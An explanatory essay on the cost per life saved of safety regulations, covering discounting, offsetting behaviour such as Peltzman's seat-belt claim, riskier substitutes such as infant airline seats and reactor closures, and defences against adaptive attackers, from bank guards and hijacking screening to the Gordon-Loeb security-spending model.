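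The objection does less harm to the cost estimates, because a supply curve lists what money could buy, including controls that no one adopted. But the objection may explain a conflict between the two studies. Tengs and Graham found no relationship between a regulation's cost-effectiveness and whether the government had implemented it, whereas Morrall's final rules had a median cost of $2 million per life saved and his rejected rules $289 million. If Tengs and Graham counted many rejected rules as adopted, their data would obscure this difference. Officials seem to have rejected the worst options, even if they didn't fund the rest in order of cost-effectiveness.

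Heinzerling also found some measures listed several times with very different costs. Two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants were $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, and controls at phosphorus plants appeared five times. Suppose two measures each actually cost $1 million per life-year, but one analyst puts the first at $200,000 and another puts the second at $5 million. A planner who moves money from the second to the first expects to save 25 times as many life-years but saves no more than before. Any ranking of uncertain estimates has this bias, because measures with underestimated costs tend to rank near the top. The true supply curve is probably flatter than the published one, but it is unlikely to be completely flat. The median toxin control costs about 150 times as much as the median medical measure, and twentyfold disagreements between estimates can't easily explain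 that gap.

Errors also widen the spread of estimates. Puskin and Bunger (1996), two EPA staff members, reported that errors carried over from secondary sources had greatly inflated the estimated cost of controlling radioactive emissions at sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at uranium fuel plants, the entries that someone interested in nuclear safety would look up first. The school bus figures in *Dying Too Soon* are also inconsistent. It reports that seat belts cost $1.6 million a year and save one child a year. A child's life is about 19 life-years even with later years discounted at 5 percent, so the cost should be under $100,000 per life-year, not the $2.8 million reported.

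The lists also leave out many benefits. Tengs and colleagues counted only years of life saved, so their figures for pollution controls don't include preventing nonfatal illnesses or protecting rivers and wildlife. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures also have benefits she didn't count. That is true, and car safety equipment prevents a great many injuries, but Heinzerling is probably right that the lists omit more of the benefits of environmental rules, since safety measures such as motorcycle helmet laws don't protect ecosystems. The omission matters less when comparing cars with aircraft than when comparing either with pollution controls.

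### Discounting lives

The dispute over discounting is partly about ethics. Tengs and Graham discounted future years of life at 5 percent a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last of the 42 years gained counts as about an eighth of a year. A death prevented 30 years from now counts as less than a quarter of a death prevented today. Heinzerling objects that a person who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, and that few members of the public would accept such a trade. She points out that at this rate, a billion deaths 500 years from now would matter less than one death today.

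Tengs defended discounting future lives with an argument known as the Keeler–Cretin paradox. Suppose $1 million saves one life today and money invested at 5 percent doubles in about 14 years. If a life saved later counts as much as one saved now, the planner should wait 14 years and save two, then wait again and save four, and so on, never spending anything. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the reason to wait. Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, made a similar case in reply to Heinzerling's earlier article.

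Heinzerling replies that saving a life may cost more later, and that pollution released today can't be prevented 14 years from now. Both points are sound, and they show that the paradox depends on the planner being free to postpone. They don't show that the right discount rate is zero. The costs of a rule also arrive at different times, so an analyst has to compare years somehow.

Morrall used a discount rate of 10 percent. At that rate, if a cancer rule prevents deaths 20 years after people stop breathing in the carcinogen, discounting makes each life saved 6.7 times as expensive. His median cancer rule cost 75 times as much per life saved as his median safety rule, so a 20-year delay would leave about an elevenfold gap unexplained. A 40-year delay would account for a factor of 45, which is most of the gap. Discounting should change the order of the car and aircraft rules much less, because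 a steering column or a fire-resistant cushion protects people as soon as it is in use.

Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, extended his list to 76 rules from 1967 to 2001 and argued that most of the specific criticisms of his first article rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He again found that cost-effectiveness varied widely and that rules against accidents and heart disease did better than rules against cancer. The second finding is the most secure result of this literature because it also fits the medians from Tengs and colleagues, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the discount rate.

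### How agencies value lives now

US agencies use different values of a statistical life (VSL). The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, over 50% more than the $9.0 million the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to set its price for radiation dose. Until 2003, all EPA offices used a value derived from 26 studies, whose results ranged from $0.9 million to $20.9 million in 2002 dollars (EPA 2017). The agency then used $5.5 million in 1999 dollars, or between $10 million and $11 million today, for a set of air-pollution rules. It no longer values the health benefits of such rules in dollars.

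The choice of VSL makes little difference for Morrall's list. In 2025 dollars, 14 of his 26 final rules cost less per life saved than $14.2 million. The count is also 14 at the top of the Department of Transportation's range, just under $20 million, and 13 at the bottom, about $8 million. The costs are so spread out that only one rule falls inside the range. The car and aircraft rules in the table cost less per life saved than any of these values, while the radiation rules cost more than all of them.

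OMB used to publish such rankings. It printed its first "league table", of 50 rules, with the 1992 budget, and later one of ten rules from 1995 to 2000. But a ranking can include only rules that someone has analysed, and according to *Three misconceptions about federal regulation*, published rules rarely contain quantitative estimates, even though executive orders require them.

Morrall's 44 rules were likewise a small part of the many hundreds agencies had issued over two decades. He couldn't include the late-1960s requirement that cars have seat belts, because the information on it was too incomplete. Belts account for more than half of the lives saved in Kahane's estimates for 2012, so Morrall's list omits the road safety measure that saved the most lives.

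## Safety rules that change behaviour or push people to riskier alternatives

Analysts who estimate cost per life saved usually assume that a safety rule won't change how people behave. But a driver whose car has an air bag may drive faster, which economists call offsetting behaviour. This reduces the gain among the people the rule protects and can endanger others around them. A safety rule may also make flying so expensive that a family drives instead, which is called substitution. It causes deaths in a different activity, where the agency that wrote the rule may never look for them.

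### Peltzman's claim

In the early 1970s, engineering studies implied that American road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the safety devices that the law required in cars. Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of the rate without the rules, and concluded in 1975 that drivers' responses had cancelled virtually all of this gain. According to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, fewer car occupants seemed to be dying, but there were more accidents and more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, so the total was unchanged.

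In theory, drivers accept some risk in order to travel faster, as Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. Suppose that, at her present speed, driving 1 km/h faster would save a driver time worth $100 a year and add $100 a year to her expected injury costs. She has no reason to change her speed. An air bag that makes injuries 20 percent less costly cuts the added injury cost to $80, so she gains by speeding up until it is back at $100. In theory she could keep all the extra safety, trade all of it for speed, or even end up less safe than before.

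By Elvik and colleagues' estimate, deaths rise by 20 percent when traffic speeds up by 3.4 percent, which is less than 3 km/h on a road where traffic averages 80 km/h. Drivers might not notice such a change, so Peltzman's result is not absurd. But to cancel the effect of seat belts, which Kahane puts at 42 percent fewer deaths, belted drivers would have to go about 10 percent faster.

Other researchers used similar methods and got very different results. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations were unstable when reconstructed, and argues that he chose some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting,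 but much less than the direct effect of the safety devices. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found a sizeable but imprecisely estimated effect.

Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". He told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still believes that any regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and says the remaining debate is about how much.

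Safety measures probably change behaviour more in some groups than in others. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers have far more to gain from speed than commuters do. Research on cyclists is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which men, but not women, rode faster in helmets, and a meta-analysis which found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effects.

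Winston and colleagues looked for offsetting behaviour among individual drivers because aggregate data can make safety devices look more effective than they are if cautious drivers buy them first. The researchers followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with an air bag and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy a car with either device. After accounting for this, the researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

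The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Only 16 accidents in the sample caused an evident injury or worse. Between 12 and 32 percent of the cars had air bags, so a 20 percent cut in injuries in those cars would have prevented about one such accident at most. Air bags also don't prevent collisions, so the number of collisions would have stayed the same even if drivers had not changed their behaviour. The result for antilock brakes is more suggestive, since they are supposed to prevent collisions.

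### Seat belt laws and people outside the car

Seat belts allow a sharper test, because they protect only the people who wear them. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths should rise among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for such a rise in all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's belt law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed by the end of 1997.

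The laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement), and by about 11 points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else (secondary enforcement). Cohen and Einav estimated in three ways how belt use affected deaths per mile. The table gives the percentage change in deaths when belt use rises by one percent.

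| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare states and years | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Also remove lasting differences between states | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Also use only the changes in belt use that the laws explain | −0.13 | −0.04 (not significant) |

In the first row, belt use appears to increase deaths both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav attribute this to people buckling up more where driving is dangerous. The second row removes permanent differences in danger between states, but a state might still promote belts because its deaths have started to rise. The third row addresses this by using the timing and type of the laws, which depended mostly on politics. This method also reduces the effect of errors in measuring belt use. Some earlier studies that reported offsetting behaviour had gone no further than an analysis like the one in the first row.

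The third row does not rule out some offsetting, since the top of its 95 percent range is a rise of about 0.2 percent in deaths among people outside cars. But about 35,000 car occupants died each year, compared with 5,000 people outside cars, so even that rise would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars.

Cohen and Einav estimate that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, at most about half of NHTSA's estimate of 5,536. They attribute the gap to NHTSA's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of belt use observed on the road. More reckless driving by people wearing belts could also contribute, but deaths outside cars should then have risen too, so it probably explains little of the gap. If NHTSA's method overstated the effect of belts, Kahane's count of lives saved by belts may also be too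 high.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary enforcement laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. The effect of secondary enforcement was smaller and depended on the statistical model. Deaths had not been falling faster in the states that were about to pass primary laws. The reduction was about 5 percent in the year the law took effect and 8 or 9 percent from the fourth year on. It should have shrunk if drivers had gradually taken more risks as they got used to belts.

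Most of their models show no effect on people outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues give more weight to populous states, switching from secondary to primary enforcement is associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. In one of Cohen and Einav's models, primary laws were associated with about 8 percent more such deaths, though this result disappears in other versions. So there may be a small offset, but the evidence rules out the complete offset that Peltzman reported, at least for seat belts.

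### Infant seats on aircraft

The United States has long let children under two fly on an adult's lap, which gives them little protection in a crash. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) end this exemption. The FAA resisted, arguing in a 1995 report to Congress that mandatory child seats would prevent at most five deaths in the air in ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths, because some parents who had to buy another ticket would drive instead.

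By 2003 the FAA was planning to require child seats after all. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated what such a rule would do. Children under two accounted for about 6.5 million boardings a year on American airlines, and 27.7 passengers died for every 100 million boardings. About 30 percent of deaths occurred in crashes that someone survived, and Newman and colleagues assumed that a child seat could help only in those. They took a restrained child to have half the risk of other passengers in such a crash, and an unrestrained child to have 2.5 times the risk of a restrained one, or 1.25 times that of other passengers. The number of deaths the rule would prevent each year is therefore:

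6.5 million × (27.7 ÷ 100 million) × 0.3 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 0.4

Estimates of how many deaths child seats would prevent range from 0.05 to 1.6 a year, depending on how well the seats are assumed to work. Those assumptions come partly from car crashes. In survivable plane crashes, only about 60 percent of deaths are due to impact, and a seat gives less protection against the heat and smoke that cause most of the rest. But a seat may also help in an evacuation, because parents may struggle to find and carry out a child who has been thrown from a lap.

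If a round trip costs $200 for each child, the rule costs $520 million a year, or about $1.3 billion per death prevented. This is nearly eight times the cost per life of the most expensive rule in the table of Morrall's figures, even without adjusting for inflation since 2002. If a trip cost only $20, the cost per death prevented would still be $128 million. Part of the ticket price is a transfer from parents to airlines, because a child who takes a seat that would have flown empty costs the airline very little. The FAA modelled letting parents use an empty adjacent seat for free, and found this far better than a mandatory rule.

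These costs are based on the assumption that no family changes its travel plans. Newman and colleagues calculate that if more than 5.4 percent of families drove instead, the rule would kill more people than it saved. They assumed that a family drove 300 extra miles for each boarding it gave up. If it drove only 200, about 13 percent of families could switch before deaths rose. They also assumed that the families' risk per mile was about 30 percent of the national average. If it were equal to the average, the threshold would be only 1 percent.

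They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving. The FAA's model put the share at about 20 percent, which the NTSB considered too high. In 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a federal requirement in *Restraint use on aircraft* and said that no data supported the concern about switching. But even a weak response to higher fares would be enough for the rule to do net harm. If two parents pay $200 each, a third ticket raises the family's fares by half. The harm would then outweigh the benefit if the share of families who drive instead rose by just over 0.1 percentage points for each one percent increase in fares.

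The NTSB also pointed out that its recommendation covered every kind of flying, including private aircraft, on which 622 people died in 2003. A requirement there would probably push fewer families onto the roads, since they don't buy tickets for children on private planes. For airlines, the objections to Newman's estimate don't seem strong enough to reverse it. The estimate left out nonfatal injuries, including those from turbulence, but on the roads serious nonfatal injuries are about 80 times as common as deaths, whereas in air travel they are less common than deaths. Counting them would probably strengthen the case against the rule.

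The NTSB eventually closed its 1990 recommendation, judging the FAA's action unacceptable. The exemption for children under two was still in force when *Babies Have a Right to a Safe Seat with proper Restraints* (2012) called for its abolition.

### Avoiding planes and closing reactors

Fear can also push people to riskier alternatives, without any safety rule. American air travel fell substantially after the attacks of September 2001, and some of the people who stopped flying presumably drove. By Newman's figures, if 10 million boardings were replaced by 300-mile drives at the average road risk of the time, about 28 people would die on the roads, compared with about three in the air. Road deaths would fall to about eight if drivers were sober and used rural interstates, as Newman and colleagues assume for families. Travellers who stayed at home would add none, so the toll depends on how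 many drove. Airport security has the same side effect if queues persuade people to drive, so any estimate of its effectiveness needs to allow for the extra road deaths.

Closing nuclear reactors, as Germany and Japan did after the Fukushima accident, raises a similar problem. If coal plants replace the lost electricity, they release more fine particles, which kill people through heart and lung disease. If electricity also becomes more expensive, some households may heat their homes less in winter, which is dangerous for the old and the sick.

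Suppose closing a reactor makes coal plants run more, and the extra pollution kills 100 people a year. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. At that rate, closing the reactor saves lives overall only if a meltdown would kill more than 370,000 people on average. The threshold falls to 130,000 at the highest of the accident rates in the worldwide record, one per 1,300 reactor-years.

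The result depends heavily on the estimate of 100 deaths a year. Researchers cannot identify the people killed by a particular power plant's pollution, so they multiply the extra pollution by an estimate of how much mortality rises with it. If the true effect is half as large, the break-even number of deaths per meltdown also halves. If wind and solar power replace nine-tenths of the reactor's output, the break-even number falls to 37,000. This holds only if the closure caused the new wind and solar plants to be built. If companies would have built them anyway, the plants could have replaced coal instead, and the closure still causes 100 deaths a year.

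Comparing deaths alone also understates the case for closing reactors, because a large nuclear accident can make land uninhabitable and force many people to move, and these effects may account for most of its cost. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), 100 deaths a year are worth $1.4 billion. Wheatley and colleagues estimate one accident at least as costly as Fukushima per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. Even at the higher rate, avoiding such accidents would be worth 100 lives a year only if each accident cost about $48 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. If the closure caused only one extra death a year, because renewables replaced nearly all the lost electricity, the break-even cost would be about $480 billion. The argument for closure is therefore much stronger in a country that can replace its reactors without burning more coal.

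### Calculating the net effect

Offsetting behaviour and substitution fit into one formula:

net deaths prevented = G × (1 − k) − M × (R_alternative − R_regulated)

G is the number of deaths the measure would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour, and k is the share of that gain lost to offsetting behaviour. M is the amount of activity the measure moves elsewhere. R_alternative and R_regulated are the deaths per unit of activity in the place people move to and the place they leave. If the alternative is safer, the last term becomes a gain. The same term would apply to a rule that moved AI development to less careful companies.

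For infant seats, G is 0.4 deaths a year and k is zero, because restraining infants doesn't make pilots take more risks. Newman's assumptions imply that if every family with a child under two drove instead of flying, 12.9 more people would die on the roads each year and 5.4 fewer in the air, a net increase of 7.5 deaths. If 20 percent of families switched, as the FAA estimated, the net effect would be 0.4 − 0.2 × 7.5, or about −1.1, so the rule would cause about one more death a year than it prevented. The FAA's own figure of 8.2 a year is higher, mainly because it assumed that the families would face more risk per mile. The rule breaks even if 0.4 ÷ 7.5, or about 5 percent, of families switch.

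The risks of driving and flying have both fallen since 2003. American road deaths were 1.10 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2025 (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026), compared with the 1.5 that Newman and colleagues used. The risk of flying has fallen much further. Barnett and Reig Torra put it at about one death per 80 million boardings in the safest group of countries, which includes the United States. The next table shows the rule's effect recalculated with these two rates and Newman's other assumptions, including the number of children who fly.

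| | Newman's death rates | Recent death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the rule prevents in the air each year | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Extra road deaths if every family drove | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Air deaths avoided if every family drove | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Share of families at which the rule stops saving lives | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Net extra deaths a year if 20% of families drove | 1.1 | 1.8 |

At recent death rates, the rule would do net harm if more than one family in 500 drove instead of flying. Even if flying were ten times as dangerous as the recent airline figure suggests, the threshold would be only 2.6 percent of families. As flying has become safer, a rule that makes it more expensive can prevent fewer deaths in the air, while driving remains almost as dangerous as before.

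## Spending against attackers who adapt

A thief or hijacker may observe a defence and change method or target in response, which a sharp bend in a road or a worn valve in a reactor can't do. Such an opponent is called an adaptive adversary. Travellers who drove instead of flying after September 2001 also took on a different risk, but they weren't looking for the most dangerous road. Attackers look for the weakest target, so money spent protecting one target can raise the risk at another.

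### Two banks

Suppose robbers make 100 attempts a year on a town's two banks, 50 at each, and half of them succeed. North Bank spends $1 million a year on guards, who cut the success rate there to one in ten. The robbers respond by moving 30 of their North Bank attempts to South Bank.

| | Attempts at North | Attempts at South | Successful robberies in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guards | 50 | 50 | 50 |
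| Guards at North, robbers don't respond | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Guards at North, 30 robbers move | 20 | 80 | 42 |
| Guards at both banks | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The town has only eight fewer robberies, so the guards cost $125,000 per robbery prevented. North Bank's manager believes that they cost about $43,000 per robbery prevented, because robberies there fall from 25 to 2. The formula for substitution also gives eight fewer robberies. The guards would prevent 20 robberies if no robbers switched banks, but 30 attempts move to a bank where the success rate is 40 percentage points higher, which adds 12 robberies.

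A researcher who uses South Bank as a comparison group would be even further off. Robberies there rise by 15, so she assumes they would have risen by 15 at North Bank too and credits the guards with preventing 38. Dragan's study of New York used nearby counties as its comparison group. The method is fairly safe for traffic, because few drivers would go to another county to speed, but it is risky for crime.

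Returns can also rise with spending, unlike in the invented road example. If South Bank hires guards too, the second $1 million prevents 32 robberies, four times as many as the first, because robbers no longer have an easier bank to rob. An analyst who measured only the first $1 million would have judged guards poor value.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, William Landes (1978) counts eight hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, and only 11 from 1973 to the autumn of 1976. From 5 January 1973, the government required airlines to search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. Six weeks later, the United States and Cuba, until then the hijackers' main destination, agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

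Landes related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the hijackers' chances of capture and prison and to the length of their sentences. He fitted the relationship to the years before 1973, then forecast how many hijackings would have followed if airlines had not searched passengers and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. He forecast 41 to 60 more hijackings than occurred.

The searches cost about $194 million, net of savings on air marshals and other security staff. That is $3.2 million to $4.7 million per hijacking prevented, or up to $9.3 million if the treaty with Cuba accounts for all of the effect of a higher chance of capture. In 2025 dollars, the whole range is roughly $21 million to $60 million. At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), the searches would break even if each prevented hijacking would have killed between 1.5 and 4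 people. Most hijackings of the time killed few people or none, so deaths alone probably did not justify the cost. Landes had no figures for the time passengers lost in queues, which would raise the cost, or for the harm to hijacked passengers who survived.

Hijackings also fell outside the United States, from 174 in 1968–1972 to 56 afterwards, so some observers thought hijacking had been a worldwide fad. Landes found that the chance of capture in the United States was still strongly related to American hijackings after he controlled for hijackings abroad. The American chance of capture had no significant effect on foreign hijackings, though it should have if both were following the same fad. This is also weak evidence that American security didn't simply push hijackers abroad, although other countries may have tightened their own security at the same time.

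Landes's estimates imply that if the chance of capture in 1968–1972 had been 80 percent instead of 45, there would have been 55 to 63 percent fewer hijackings, an elasticity of 1.4 to 1.7. Elasticities for road policing are between 0.1 and 0.4. But Landes's elasticity measures the response to the chance of capture, not to spending, and it covers only one kind of attack.

Enders and Sandler (1993) studied the other kinds of attack using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method let the number of attacks of each type depend on past attacks of every type. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*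 that terrorist groups have limited resources, so when one type of attack takes more resources, they turn to similar ones.

Counting attacks can miss some of the harm when terrorists change targets. According to NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

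Whether metal detectors look effective therefore depends on which attacks an evaluator counts. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, rates airport security "Promising" for reducing hijackings, and this rating does not account for any attackers who turned to kidnapping instead. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada also found fewer hijackings, but a possible shift to other attacks such as assassinations. The review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

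### Cockpit doors and air marshals

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller (2008) estimate the cost per life saved of two measures that the United States introduced or expanded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assume that without new security a similar attack would occur every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year over time. They assume that better intelligence and screening prevent half of these deaths, and they divide the other half equally among three defences on board: hardened cockpit doors, air marshals, and crew and passengers who fight back.

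Each of the three would then prevent 16.7 percent of the deaths, but air marshals are on only a small share of flights. Stewart and Mueller put that share at a tenth, so they credit marshals with preventing 1.67 percent of the deaths.

| | Cost a year | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 5 | $180 million |

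Hardened cockpit doors cost about as much per life saved as car safety equipment. They would cost less than $10 million per life saved even if they prevented only 1.4 percent of hijacking deaths, whereas air marshals would have to prevent 30 percent to meet that threshold. Stewart and Mueller deliberately chose a high attack rate to be cautious. It may be much too high, since they note that nobody had died in a hijacking within the United States in the years before 2001.

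The analysis covers only repeats of the 2001 attacks and leaves out other attacks on airliners, such as bombs, which a cockpit door cannot stop. It therefore gives the doors full credit for every hijacking they prevent, even if the hijackers then attack in another way. The doors cost about $62 million a year in 2025 dollars, the value of 4.4 lives at the current VSL. They would stop being worthwhile only if would-be hijackers killed, by other means, about 46 of the 50 people the doors are credited with saving each year. Air marshals are not worth their cost even if no attackers switch methods.

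The same researchers judge air marshals more harshly in later work. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, their book on airline security estimates that marshals cost more than $1 billion a year and cut the risk of an attack by only 0.2 percent. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) considers cutting the marshals' budget by three-quarters, doubling the budget of a programme that arms pilots, and adding second barriers in front of cockpits. Those changes would save about $860 million a year.

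Defenders can adapt too. Before 2001, crews expected hijackers to negotiate, so they did not resist. During the attacks, passengers on the fourth plane learned what had happened to the others and fought back. Stewart and Mueller argue that this change of attitude may deter hijackers more than either cockpit doors or air marshals, and it costs nothing. The 2001 attacks depended on surprise, so carrying them out made a repeat harder.

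### Hidden and visible car trackers

Thieves can avoid a car with a visible lock, but not one with a hidden device. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter that police can switch on after someone reports the car stolen. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars overall. They also made three times as many arrests for thefts of cars with Lojack.

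Ayres and Levitt found that in central cities, every three trackers prevented one car theft a year, mostly of cars without a tracker. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so car thieves don't seem to have turned to burglary. An additional tracker benefited society by 15 times its cost, but drivers had little reason to buy one because the buyer or the insurer received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

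A small number of trackers can have this effect because professional thieves steal many cars. In an example from University of Notre Dame lecture slides, 3 percent of cars have a tracker, and a chop shop, a garage that strips stolen cars for parts, takes in 50 cars a year. The chance that at least one of them has a tracker is 1 − 0.97^50, or 78 percent. In Los Angeles the trackers led police to 53 chop shops.

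Air marshals are also a hidden defence, so in principle they could deter attacks on flights they aren't on. But a hijacker who plans to die attacks only once. According to Mueller and Stewart (2018), in *The TSA has a new program that could spy on you*, marshals are on about 5 percent of flights, so he has about a 95 percent chance of not meeting one. A chop shop that faced a 5 percent risk with each stolen car would be out of business within a year, but the same risk probably deters few suicide attackers.

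In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had the same tracker, because Ford's dealers fitted Lojack to certain new models in some states and advertised it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) finds that thefts of these cars fell by 48 percent, but that extra thefts of the same models in states without the system offset 18 percent of the reduction. For every 100 thefts of protected cars that would otherwise have happened, the tracker prevented 48 and caused about nine elsewhere, a net reduction of 39.

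An earlier draft of the study, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), reported that thieves had replaced most of the thefts the tracker prevented. By the later estimate, this visible defence kept more than four-fifths of its local effect after displacement. Estimates of displacement are evidently fragile, even for a well-documented programme.

Other criminals seem not to have moved at all. After a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) treated this as a natural experiment, since the police had not chosen the locations because of car theft. Car thefts fell sharply near the guards and did not change appreciably further away. But if the thieves from one guarded block spread out over 20 others, thefts on each would rise by only a twentieth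 of the local fall, which would be hard to detect. The study does rule out a large benefit for neighbouring streets, like the one Ayres and Levitt found for cars without trackers.

### Assigning probabilities to an attacker

The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a version of the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for terrorism. Analysts multiply the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this method can misdirect spending because an attacker can learn more before choosing what to do.

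In one example, an attacker can use plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker knows only these odds, he will choose B, so heavy protection against B is best and saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Suppose instead that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and falls back on A if it won't.

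| Defence | Lives saved if the attacker knows only the odds | Lives saved if he can test plan B first |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 540,000 | 540,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 480,000 | 576,000 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 800,000 plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000. The defender's odds are correct in both cases, but the best defence depends on what the attacker will know when he acts.

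Another of their examples shows how past data can mislead. Attacks of type A have succeeded 46 percent of the time and attacks of type B 11 percent, so a defender would strengthen the targets of type A. But skilled attackers have mostly used A and unskilled ones have mostly used B. Within each group, B has worked about twice as often as A. If the defender's spending pushed every attacker from A to B, successes would rise from 615 to about 1,030. The example doesn't explain why skilled attackers had preferred the harder method. If they chose it because it does more damage, counting successes is the wrong way to measure the loss.

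The defender's estimates can also become wrong if attackers learn which attacks the defender ranks as most likely and avoid them, since those attacks then become the least likely.

Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins, who had defended the use of PRA for terrorism, objected in a *Letter to the Editor* (2011). They wrote that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that any other method would work at full scale. Brown and Cox quote the letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) and reply that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

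Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but their invented examples can't show how often PRA misleads in practice. An analyst with good intelligence about a group's plans may do well with it. Brown and Cox also say that expert forecasts of what adversaries will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. This empirical claim matters more for actual budgets than the examples do.

Instead of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the attacker might know. In their example, this means partly protecting against both plans, which limits the deaths to 200,000 whichever plan succeeds. They also suggest letting attackers learn about strong defences. If the attacker could test both plans beforehand, there would be a 28 percent chance that he would find neither worked and give up. Hidden car trackers rely on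 secrecy instead, because thieves can't tell which cars to avoid.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a widely used model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. A breach has probability *v* if the firm spends nothing and would cost *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Suppose every dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that spending *z* reduces the probability to *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective spending is. The firm wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss, *z* + *vL*e^(−*kz*). The best amount is

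*z* = ln(*kvL*) ÷ *k*

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*) ÷ *x*, where *x* = *kvL*. That share is never more than 1/e, so the firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss.

A firm with a 50 percent chance of a $10 million breach has an expected loss of $5 million. If each $1 million spent halves the risk, the firm should spend $1.8 million, or 36 percent of the expected loss. If each $100,000 halves the risk, it should spend only $0.5 million, because it soon has little risk left to remove. If halving the risk takes $4 million, it should spend nothing.

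The ceiling also holds if each additional dollar removes a smaller percentage of the remaining risk than the one before. This is true of the hypothetical road programme, whose best budget is about $3 billion, or 21 percent of the $14.2 billion value of preventing 1,000 deaths, based on the VSL.

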